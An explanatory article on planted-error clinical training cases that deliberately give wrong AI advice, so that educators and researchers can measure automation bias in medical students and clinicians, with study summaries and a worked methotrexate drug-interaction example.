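# Planting wrong AI advice in clinical training cases to test for automation bias

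## What planted-error cases are and the bias they test for

A planted-error case is a training case in which the author deliberately makes part of a computer's advice wrong, or removes a warning that the computer should have given. Medical educators use these cases to test whether students and junior doctors check an AI tool's recommendations and overrule the bad ones. Researchers use them to measure automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking of the evidence. The idea comes from aviation psychology of the 1990s and reached medicine through studies of clinical decision support. This is software that gives clinicians alerts, diagnoses or treatment suggestions, whether or not it uses AI.

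In a simple example, a third-year student works through a vignette, a short written patient case, about a 46-year-old man with pneumonia. An AI tool recommends amoxicillin and gives a fluent justification. The allergy page of the man's record, one click away, shows that six years earlier his throat swelled and he collapsed after taking a penicillin tablet. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so following the advice could kill him. The case author deliberately wrote the wrong recommendation and set the software to log which pages the student opens.

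| What the student does | What the instructor learns |
|---|---|
| Prescribes amoxicillin without opening the allergy page | The student did not check. The tool's advice took the place of a routine safety step. |
| Opens the allergy page and prescribes amoxicillin anyway | The student may have read the entry without taking it in, trusted the tool over the record, or not known that amoxicillin is a penicillin. The log cannot separate these, so the instructor has to ask. |
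| Opens the allergy page and chooses a different class of antibiotic | The student caught the error. One case does not show whether the same student would accept good advice. |
| Rejects the advice without opening the allergy page | The prescription is safe, but perhaps by luck. A student who distrusts every recommendation will also throw away the sound ones. |

A student who did not know that amoxicillin is a penicillin would probably have made the same mistake without the tool. The cause would then be a gap in knowledge rather than automation bias.

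Asking trainees for their reasons can distinguish between answers that look the same on paper. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a June 2026 study, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI output and gave a reason for each change. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the standard grade of suspicion, their reasons split fairly evenly among three groups: the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, they trusted the AI more than their first judgment, or the reason was something else or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Although these reasons are self-reported, some of the category changes seem to have come from residents who went back to the image, while the changes in confidence alone look more like reassurance without a second look.

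### The terms

A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the student prescribes amoxicillin because the tool recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The same vignette can test for omission errors if the student chooses amoxicillin without advice and the prescribing software, which normally warns about allergies, gives no warning.

Verification means looking up the information that would confirm or refute the advice, which here is the allergy page. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so judging whether a learner is complacent requires knowing how reliable the system is. A complacent learner may go a long time without making a mistake if the advice happens to be right.

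Authority bias, giving advice extra weight because of its source, is easy to confuse with automation bias because students defer to consultants and textbooks as well as to computers. One way to separate the two is to keep the advice the same and change its label. *World of ScoreCraft*, a 2025 experiment on classifying sleep stages, used this method. Every correct recommendation came from one human technologist's scoring, but the screen attributed half of the recommendations to a human and half to an AI system.

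The learner's goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) makes a similar distinction between "misuse", which is relying on automation too much, and "disuse", which is neglecting it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests that a clinician who relies on AI well might form hypotheses before consulting the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence, and verify any disagreement. Sánchez offers this as one end of a continuum, without evidence yet that it improves patients' outcomes.

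Under-reliance on AI deserves more attention than it usually gets in this field. Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. Some of the physicians with access may have dismissed good suggestions, or they may have used the tool badly. In either case, a course that rewards only suspicion of AI advice could make the problem worse.

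Drawing on a health care case study of alerting systems, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" hides several different mechanisms and so encourages the wrong remedy, usually more training or a new procedure. It is safest to use the term to describe what a learner did and leave the cause open.

### From cockpits to prescribing software

Airlines automated their cockpits largely to reduce human error. In the mid-1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, argued that automation was also creating new kinds of error. In a 1998 study, *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights that contained opportunities for omission and commission errors. They described automation bias as a shortcut in which pilots use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and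 processing".

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, measured automation bias in 80 undergraduates who worked a simplified cockpit on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or they passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

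Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and 23.1% followed all six, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted the advice. Overall, aided students still did better, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for unaided students. An overall score would have shown only this benefit, so planted errors are needed to reveal the harm when the system fails.

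Skitka's students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, but they still followed its wrong directives. A learner who professes distrust of AI may therefore still follow it. The experiment is limited because its participants were students earning course credit. The commission figure also has no comparison group, because the unaided students received no directives.

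Medicine took up these ideas as hospitals installed alerting and prescribing software. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed studies from several fields, with a focus on health care. They noted that most research found that decision support improved overall performance, but often overlooked the new errors it could introduce. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* later reported both omission and commission errors in simulated prescribing experiments.

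The clinical evidence on automation bias is still uneven. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that studies differed widely in how they reported the bias and that few tested it statistically against a control condition. Nine years later, Sánchez reached a similar judgment about AI. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong, but that finding comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The evidence that AI helps clinicians detect cancers and polyps is much stronger because it comes from large randomized trials.

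### Why people stop checking, and why some look and still follow

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered an influential explanation of automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Until then, researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitored automated systems, and automation bias in people who received advice from such systems. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

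People with several things to do have to ration their attention, and a system that is usually right is an obvious place to use less of it. Each correct recommendation raises their trust and makes checking seem less worthwhile, so they check a little less. Because the system is usually right, this usually does no harm, and the saved effort reinforces the habit. With an aid like Skitka's, which was right about 94% of the time, someone who verified every directive would find a fault roughly once in 17 checks, and the other 16 would seem like wasted work.

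Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If that is right, warning students that AI makes mistakes will not do much. They also tied complacency to heavy workloads in which manual tasks compete with the automated one. In medicine, however, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify, so a student working alone on one vignette without interruptions can still show it.

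The loop can also run in reverse, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested both directions in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could open the system's readings to verify the diagnosis. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start of the session. The early failure also raised the share of necessary readings that students checked, from 92.0% to 97.4% in the groups that worked longest with the aid, and the difference persisted even as their trust recovered.

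Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had seen five. The experiment is therefore better evidence that seeing the AI fail makes people more vigilant than that a long run of successes gradually makes them less vigilant.

Automation bias also explains why a student might open the allergy page and still prescribe the penicillin. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven participants had followed the aid. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three recalled a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the reading was much lower. Only one participant knew that the evidence contradicted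 the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly say why.

Manzey and colleagues call the middle pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". Their first experiment, with 56 students, had also suggested this pattern, since 11 of the 18 who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked everything necessary. Participants who caught the error spent longer on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

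In a clinical case, a click on the right page is weak evidence that the learner checked the advice. Time spent on the page is somewhat better evidence, and asking the learner what was on it is better still. The proportions probably will not carry over to medicine, because eleven people is a small group and the engineering students had trained on a system whose readings clearly contradicted the aid. Clinical findings are often ambiguous, so a learner can more easily notice a contradiction and explain it away.

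### Why this matters for trainees now

Trainees are entering a profession that already uses AI. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023 (*AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 2026). In a national survey of Italian neurology residents, 50.3% reported often or always using AI instead of textbooks (*Education Research: Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Training Gap*, January 2026).

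The second figure is more worrying because a textbook is one of the things a trainee would use to check an AI tool's advice. Frequent use does not prove uncritical use, but trainees often lack the knowledge that lets experienced clinicians check much of what they read from memory. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, notes that resident doctors and non-specialists may benefit from AI assistance but also be more prone to accept it uncritically, though it cites only a few studies for this.

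### Three uses, three designs

Instructors and researchers build planted-error cases to measure a group, to teach, or to examine an individual, and a case that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

Researchers measure a group to estimate how often people like its members follow wrong advice, or whether a change to the tool makes them do so less. Because the results come from many participants, each person may need to see only one planted error, as half of the students did in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Stopping at one is useful because people who have just caught an error check more carefully afterwards. The advice should otherwise resemble what the real system would produce. In the sleep-staging experiment, 20% of the recommendations were wrong, to match the usual disagreement between human scorers, and the wrong answers were mistakes that scorers commonly make.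 Researchers also need a comparison group and must keep the planted error secret until the last participant has finished.

Teaching reverses several of these choices. The instructor picks an error for what it teaches, and can plant errors far more often than a real tool would make them. The error needs to stay secret only until the debriefing, the guided discussion after a simulated case, when the instructor discloses it and the group examines it. Aviation is the usual model. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, from January 2026, notes that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, and recommends regular simulation to teach clinicians when to trust and when to question AI. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends simulation with deliberately wrong AI advice, alongside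 habits such as making an independent assessment first.

Examining an individual is the most demanding use of planted-error cases, because the result has consequences for that person. Every planted error must be catchable, meaning that a learner at the intended level can detect it from the case or from a reference provided. The examination also needs cases with sound advice, or a candidate could pass by rejecting all the advice. It needs many cases because a student who catches half of planted errors has an even chance of passing a one-case examination, but one chance in 64 of catching six out of six.

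Using more cases creates another problem, because each error a candidate spots is a warning to look for the next, and examination candidates expect traps anyway. Scoring the reasoning as well as the decision partly addresses this. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, from May 2026, describes a simulation with predefined AI faults in which learners must find the anomaly, correct it, and explain how much human supervision the system needs. *From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 framework for trainees who edit AI-drafted clinical notes, adds a measure that is harder to satisfy with a lucky guess, in which trainees rate how thoroughly they think they caught the errors and then compare that rating with the number they caught.

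## Writing a wrong recommendation that the learner could catch

A planted error tests for automation bias only if the learner could have caught it. For example, a student who accepts amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy because they don't know it is a penicillin would be wrongly scored as deferring to the AI.

Most of the work in writing a case goes into preventing that confusion. It takes five steps:

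1. Choose the learning objective, stated as something the learner does.
2. Choose a type of error that this behaviour would expose.
3. Put the contradicting evidence where a careful learner would find it.
4. Ask experts how dangerous the error is, and how sure they are that it is an error.
5. Try the case on similar learners without any AI advice.

### A model: nine prescribing scenarios

David Lyell and colleagues followed most of these steps in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, their 2017 experiment with 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. The students used simulated prescribing software to order medicines for nine hypothetical hospital patients. Each patient had a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software gave correct alerts. For another three, it gave none,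 and the students knew that it was not checking. For the last three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

Four hospital doctors, a pharmacology registrar and two pharmacists advised on the scenarios, and a consultant physician specializing in pharmacology reviewed them. A clinical pharmacist then separately rated the severity of the nine errors, judging one potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. A medicine counted as an error only if the patient should avoid it under all circumstances. Every other medicine on the list had to be clearly safe, so that no student could lose marks over a debatable choice.

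The students also had the means to catch the errors. The tasks came from observing prescribing on a hospital ward, and students at this stage had typically completed a national prescribing curriculum. They could open a standard drug reference, the Australian Medicines Handbook, from the alerts, the medication chart and the ordering screens. Lyell's team told them to trust the handbook if it disagreed with an alert.

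| Software support | Missed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | Left out a safe medicine (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students without alerts (first row) still missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines, although the handbook was a click away. Faulty support raised that rate by 28.7 percentage points. So roughly five in eight of the omissions under faulty support would be expected even without alerts, from students who did not know about the danger or did not look. For commission errors, the share is about one in nine. The false alerts were therefore a much cleaner test of deference than the missing ones, in the same students and scenarios.

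However, students could easily make the mistake of obeying a false alert. Lyell and colleagues had told them to handle any prescribing error by leaving the medicine out, so an unsure student could omit a safe drug and feel cautious. Prescribing a dangerous drug because a tool recommends it is a more active mistake, so the 64.3% figure may not apply to it.

The experiment also tested whether harder scenarios or interruptions made automation bias worse, and neither did. Simple scenarios had six pieces of clinical information and three medicines to prescribe, while complex ones had 17 pieces of information and eight medicines. In some of the simple scenarios, the software interrupted students with a dose calculation while they were reading about a drug. With faulty support, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79.2% of simple scenarios, 79.3% of interrupted ones and 75.0% of complex ones.

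Difficulty may still matter, because the extra detail in the complex scenarios barely made the errors harder to find. Without any alerts, students missed 48.3% of the errors in complex scenarios and 45.8% in simple ones. Interruptions were also easy to recover from, since half-finished orders stayed on the screen. A case author who adds more history to a vignette therefore probably won't make the planted error harder to catch. However, longer lists did lead students without alerts to wrongly leave out a safe medicine more often, in 12.5% of complex scenarios compared with 3.3% of simple ones.

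### Choosing the objective and the type of error

The objective of a planted-error case should be something a single action can show, such as "Checks the patient's current medicines before accepting a new one." From that objective, the case writer can work out what the advice has to get wrong, where the evidence belongs and which click to log. "Understands the limits of AI" is a poor objective because no single action shows it.

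One clinical topic can supply several types of error. The errors below all concern patients who take or might start methotrexate, a drug that blocks the action of folic acid. Doctors prescribe it in low weekly doses for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis.

| Type of error | What the tool does | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Attributes a sore throat and mouth ulcers to a viral infection | The drug chart lists methotrexate, and that morning's blood count shows very few white cells |
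| Wrong drug or dose | Writes 15 mg a day for arthritis | The drug reference gives a weekly dose |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends starting methotrexate for arthritis | A clinic letter shows that the patient is ten weeks pregnant |
| Sound premises, false conclusion | Notes that folic acid can weaken methotrexate, and advises stopping the patient's folic acid | The drug reference limits that warning to cancer treatment, and this patient has arthritis |
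| Missing alert | Gives no warning when the prescriber adds an antibiotic that interacts with methotrexate | The medication list and the drug reference |

The type of error seems to affect how much harm faulty support does. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students overlooked about twice as many drug interactions (60 against 28) and contraindicated drugs (116 against 57) when the alert was missing as they did with no support at all. For wrong doses the rise was much smaller, from 55 to 72. The experiment was not designed to compare types of error, and the counts for the faulty condition cover slightly more scenarios, so this is only a hint. It suggests that interactions and contraindications are good errors to start with.

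An error with true premises and a false conclusion is the hardest to write, and it may be the most useful with today's language models. The premises all pass a fact-check, so the learner has to notice that the conclusion does not follow for this patient. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, propose a version for students in the early years. Students receive a case with an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses, some of them plausible but inconsistent with the patient's physiology, and check the list against what they know of how the disease works. Liu and colleagues have not tested this teaching idea.

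### One case in full

The patient in this illustration is invented. She is 64, has rheumatoid arthritis, and takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week with folic acid. For three days she has had pain when urinating, without fever or back pain. Her kidney function is normal and she has no allergies. The laboratory has grown *E. coli* that is sensitive to the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (also called co-trimoxazole or Bactrim) and to the cephalosporin cefalexin. The learner is a final-year student, and the objective is to check a patient's current medicines for interactions before prescribing.

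The AI tool recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. This advice is believable because the drug was the fourth most commonly prescribed antibiotic in the United States, according to the 2018 cohort study *Trimethoprim use for urinary tract infection and risk of adverse outcomes*. *A deadly prescription* (Hamid, Lashari and colleagues, 2018) lists urinary infections among its common uses.

This advice is dangerous for the patient. Methotrexate blocks an enzyme that cells need to use folate, and bone marrow needs a steady supply of folate to make blood cells. Trimethoprim also acts against folate. GPnotebook, a reference site for clinicians, suggests that the two effects may add together, although the mechanism is not fully understood. Sulfamethoxazole can also raise the amount of free methotrexate in the blood, by slowing its removal through the kidneys or displacing it from the proteins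 that carry it. Together, the drugs can severely suppress the bone marrow.

Doctors do make this mistake. Cudmore, Seftel and colleagues (2014), in *Methotrexate and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole*, warned that the combination was still causing toxicity. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Methotrexate and Bactrim a Deadly Combination* describes a 60-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who was taking methotrexate and developed a severe shortage of all types of blood cell after receiving the antibiotic for a urinary infection that was causing no symptoms. *Fatal Flaw in the Folate Pathway* (Pathak, December 2025) reports the case of a patient on a stable low dose of methotrexate who died after a short course of the antibiotic for a skin infection, even though the level of methotrexate in the blood was well below the usual toxic threshold.

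The author can turn the same patient into a test of either kind of error.

| | Commission version | Omission version |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's task | Choose an antibiotic | Enter a list of medicines that includes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
| What the tool does | Recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole because the bacteria are sensitive to it, her kidney function is normal and she has no sulfonamide allergy | Shows no interaction warning, although it gave correct warnings in earlier cases |
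| The error | Prescribes it | Enters the list unchanged |
| A sound response | Chooses cefalexin, or calls a pharmacist, and gives methotrexate as the reason | Removes the antibiotic, replaces it, and gives methotrexate as the reason |

In the commission version, all three of the tool's reasons are true. The advice is wrong because of one fact the tool leaves out, so a learner who checks only the stated reasons will find no error.

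In the omission version, the screen should show no alert. A message reading "no interactions found" would be a false statement, and the case would then test whether the learner believes it, which is closer to a commission error. A missing alert is meaningful only if the learner has already seen the software give warnings when it should. The list also should not come from a named consultant, because a student might leave the antibiotic on it out of respect for the consultant, which is authority bias rather than automation bias.

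### Placing the evidence

To catch this error, the learner must know that the patient takes methotrexate and that methotrexate interacts with the antibiotic. Her medication list should include methotrexate and be one click from the advice, because that is where a doctor would look. Learners who don't remember the interaction should be able to find it in a drug reference. Mentioning methotrexate only in a scanned letter from four years ago would make the case harder, but it would then reward persistent searching, which is a different objective.

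A case can fail if the learners' reference doesn't clearly distinguish the planted error from the right answer. The US prescribing information for one brand, Major Pharmaceuticals' *METHOTREXATE tablets, for oral use* (2025), lists sulfonamide antibiotics among the drugs that may raise methotrexate levels, but it also lists penicillins, aspirin, proton pump inhibitors and "oral antibiotics" in general, which include cefalexin. It advises close monitoring if the prescriber cannot avoid the combination. A conscientious student who read it could reasonably conclude that the tool's choice was no worse than cefalexin. GPnotebook settles the question because it advises prescribers to avoid the tool's combination and consider another antibiotic. Before using a case, its author should look up both the planted error and the right answer in whatever reference the learners will have.

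Students who used a clear reference benefited from it. When students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues correctly overrode a false alert, they often cited the handbook, with comments such as "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information".

### Asking experts about severity and certainty

The methotrexate case shows why experts should rate the severity of the harm separately from their certainty that the advice is wrong. Case reports include deaths, so the harm is clearly severe, but they do not show how often it happens. *Co‐prescription of low‐dose methotrexate and trimethoprim‐sulfamethoxazole* (Sadeghi, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) compared older adults in Ontario who were taking low-dose methotrexate, matching 1,602 who received trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with 1,602 who received a cephalosporin. Within 30 days, 14 people in the first group and 15 in the second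 had died. Hospital admissions for any cause were 49% more common in the first group.

How certain a panel can be that the advice is wrong depends on the patient as well as the drugs. A panel might well split on whether anyone taking methotrexate should ever receive this antibiotic. It should be much closer to unanimous that this woman should not, because her infection is mild and a cephalosporin would work. The vignette therefore includes a culture result showing a safe alternative.

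An author who gives the patient poor kidney function, to remove all doubt that the recommendation is wrong, may add a second, unplanned error to the case. A good student might object to the methotrexate itself. The 2023 cohort study *Low-Dose Methotrexate and Serious Adverse Events Among Older Adults* found that the risks of methotrexate in people with chronic kidney disease grew as kidney function fell. For every 28 patients with moderate to severe disease who started methotrexate instead of hydroxychloroquine, another arthritis drug, one more went to hospital with a serious adverse event.

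Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) used a stricter way to establish certainty in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*. They needed photographs of leg ulcers that clearly did or did not show maceration, the softening of skin that has stayed wet for too long. One certified wound expert picked 110 images in which the answer seemed obvious. Five others then judged them independently, and only images on which all five agreed could enter the final set of 30. Independent judgment matters here because a panel that discusses cases together can reach agreement by deferring to its most senior member.

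Even so, the 481 health professionals who judged the images without AI were right only 79.3% of the time. Experts can therefore confirm that an answer is correct, but they predict poorly how many learners will find it.

### Piloting the case without AI

The surest way to find out whether learners can catch an error is to test the case without the AI. The case writer gives it to students at the intended level, with the same record and reference but no advice, and counts how many reach a safe answer. If most fail, wrong advice can cause few additional failures. If everyone fails unaided, the failure rate with wrong advice will also be 100%, and the case cannot be used to measure deference.

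No study sets a pass mark for the pilot. A rule of thumb might be that at least three-quarters of the group should succeed unaided, but a small pilot can only weed out errors that are far too hard. If 15 of 20 students succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. It also helps to show the relevant page of the reference to the students who failed and ask them again. Those who now see the problem had not looked it up. If some still cannot see it, the error is beyond them or the reference is unclear.

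A study of autism referrals shows the kind of mistake a pilot can catch. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide from children's medical notes whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. Each participant read four real cases, two of them with an AI tool that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a decision. In one case the tool wrongly suggested that the child did not have autism, but the researchers had forgotten to delete a sentence from the notes stating that the child did.

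Two of the six people who read this case with the tool got it right, compared with three of the six who read it without the tool, so the result is not strong evidence of automation bias. A small pilot without AI would probably have exposed both the leftover sentence and the high failure rate among unaided readers.

### Matching the error to the learner

An error that is a fair test for one group of learners may be impossible for another group to catch. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, reports a study run from November 2023 to January 2024 in which 133 nurses and 77 physicians judged whether wounds showed maceration. They assessed six images without AI, then six with AI recommendations, half of which were wrong. Participants without certified wound-care training agreed with the wrong recommendations 45.8% of the time, compared with 29.1% for those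 with it.

On a yes-or-no question, people who agree with wrong advice may have made the same mistake independently, and someone guessing at random would agree half the time. A difference between trained and untrained groups is therefore not enough to show that training protects people from automation bias. In the later test of 481 professionals, those with a formal wound-care or dermatology qualification were right 85.0% of the time without AI, compared with 73.2% for the others. If the two sets of images were equally hard, about 12 of the 17 percentage points between the trained and untrained groups might have been there without AI. This comparison is rough because the people and images differed, but it suggests that much of the benefit of training came from knowing more about wounds.

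Knowledge and deference are also hard to separate completely, because people who know less have less to check the advice against. Kücking and colleagues found that better unaided performance predicted less agreement with wrong advice, even after allowing for training and profession. By their estimate, someone who got every unaided image right would agree with wrong advice about 25 percentage points less often than someone who got none right. A second experiment, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), compared the influence of the AI's correctness with that of the clinician's own skills and background. Liu and colleagues report that it had 223 participants and that incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Wrong advice therefore causes mistakes beyond those people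 make unaided.

The autism study also suggests that training helps clinicians catch wrong advice, but the evidence is much weaker than the percentages suggest. When the tool was wrong, trainees made the correct decision in none of four cases, and clinicians who had finished their training did so in four of six (66.7%). If training made no difference, all four correct decisions would still fall in the trained group about one time in 14. When the tool was right, trainees did slightly better than trained clinicians (68.75% against 56.25%), which Leroy and colleagues interpret as a sign that experienced clinicians sometimes trust their own judgment too much.

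Seniority is a poor guide to what learners can catch, so an author should ask what they have been taught. Among the 481 professionals, years of work experience did not predict accuracy once the researchers accounted for other factors, but a relevant qualification did. Students who have covered penicillin allergy but not rheumatology can fairly be given the amoxicillin case, but the methotrexate case is fair only if they have a drug reference open. The author might remove the reference for junior doctors on a rheumatology ward, who should know the methotrexate interaction by heart.

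### Errors written by hand and errors collected from real models

An author wrote the methotrexate error on purpose. Most of the research has used errors of this kind, including the experiment by Lyell's team and, as Sánchez points out, a widely discussed mammography experiment whose AI was simulated. Writing the error by hand lets the author match it to the objective, make sure the reference can settle it, and produce several versions of the same vignette. But the author has to guess how an AI tool goes wrong, and may write mistakes that only a human would make, or ones so crude that students learn to look for the wrong thing.

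The March 2026 study *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes real errors made by a tool in African primary care. Reviewers found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of the 1,469 responses they examined, or 3.4%. In one, the tool read "FGC" in a patient's notes as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In another, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

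The oxygen error shows that whether learners can catch a mistake can depend on where they are. A student in Nairobi could reasonably catch it, but a student in London who had never worked at altitude would probably miss it, and the case would have measured only that lack of experience. Few case writers would think to invent such an error, which is a good reason to collect real ones.

Collecting wrong AI responses is slow. At the rate in the African study, a clinician would have to review about 29 responses to find one error, and many of those errors would be trivial or impossible to catch. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI*, used a quicker method. They gave old final-year examination questions to GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, and selected five that it had answered correctly and five that it had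 answered incorrectly. The questions already had agreed answers, so it was clear which responses were wrong.

They then asked final-year students whether each answer was correct, and 148 students consented to the use of their responses. Between 59% and 83% of those responding spotted each wrong answer, and between 47% and 64% recognized each correct one. On the jaundice question, 25% of students judged the answer correctly but gave a vague or inaccurate justification. The response rate fell from 98% on the first question to 59% on the last, so the later figures may describe only the keener students. Because the researchers asked students directly whether the AI was right, the exercise measured knowledge more than deference. Waldock and colleagues conclude that students who lack the necessary knowledge of a topic are not ready to appraise AI answers about it.

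This method is harder to use with current models, which get far fewer examination questions wrong. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which advanced language models scored 84% to 93% on licensing examinations but 45% to 69% on tasks based on clinical practice. Errors from an old model are easy to find, but they may prepare students for mistakes that their own tools no longer make. Practice-based tasks are a better place than examinations to look for errors from current models.

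The kind of mistake to look for has probably changed as well. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a November 2026 scoping review, describes a study in which more than 64% of the errors came from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The review warns that this is one study on one dataset. If the pattern holds more widely, trainees need less practice spotting false facts and more practice spotting conclusions that do not follow from true ones.

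A sensible compromise is to collect errors from the tool that learners will use and rebuild them by hand. The case writer keeps the mechanism of the mistake, such as a misread abbreviation or a normal range applied in the wrong setting, and moves it into a vignette with a clear right answer and a reference that confirms it. The rebuilt case still needs the expert ratings and the pilot without AI, because a real error is no more likely than an invented one to be the right difficulty for the learner.

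## Setting how often the advice is wrong and what learners are told

A vignette that has passed its pilot can still give misleading results, depending on which cases students see before it. Suppose two students reach the methotrexate case. The first has worked through eight cases in which the AI tool gave sound advice, and has some reason to trust it. The second has just caught three planted errors and goes straight to the medication list to look for a fourth. The case tests the first student's trust in the tool, but the second student's result reflects skill at finding planted errors.

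The case author controls this difference by choosing the share of cases with wrong advice, whether cases with correct advice come first, whether the order is fixed or random, and what learners hear about the tool beforehand (the cover story).

### Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category. For every mammogram, the software displayed a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

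The readers believed the cover story that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, as Sánchez notes, and the ten correct cases served to establish its credibility. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the software appeared to evaluate each image and then displayed a heatmap, which readers could switch off.

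| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 images with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced readers gave the correct category for two or three on average, and the very experienced readers for five or six. When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same, so a session with only correct advice would have hidden most of the difference between them. Inexperienced readers were also more easily drawn towards a category that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' score for this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for the very experienced.

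The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 images with wrong suggestions they would have read correctly alone. The very experienced group had only five members. Sánchez notes that the readings had no clinical consequences and that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The experiment is strong evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong advice, but it gives little indication of how often they would follow it at work.

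The published averages also pool all 12 errors, so they do not show whether readers handled the first one worse than the last. Research on other kinds of automation suggests this difference matters.

### The first failure

People tend to cope worst with an automated system the first time it fails. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied that first failure in a process-control simulation. One group diagnosed problems without an aid. The others used an aid that was right for several trials, then unexpectedly gave some of them wrong advice and the rest no advice.

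While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced the workload. All three measures got worse when it failed. When the aid stopped giving advice, participants mostly took longer and lost a little accuracy. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

Wickens explained the effect in a 2021 talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*. He said people respond especially badly to a first failure because they do not expect one. In one experiment he described, participants operating a simulated robotic arm practised for several hours with perfect automation and completed six good runs. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates and guided the arm into a table. The more of the task the automation had taken over, the better people did on the routine runs and the worse they did on the seventh.

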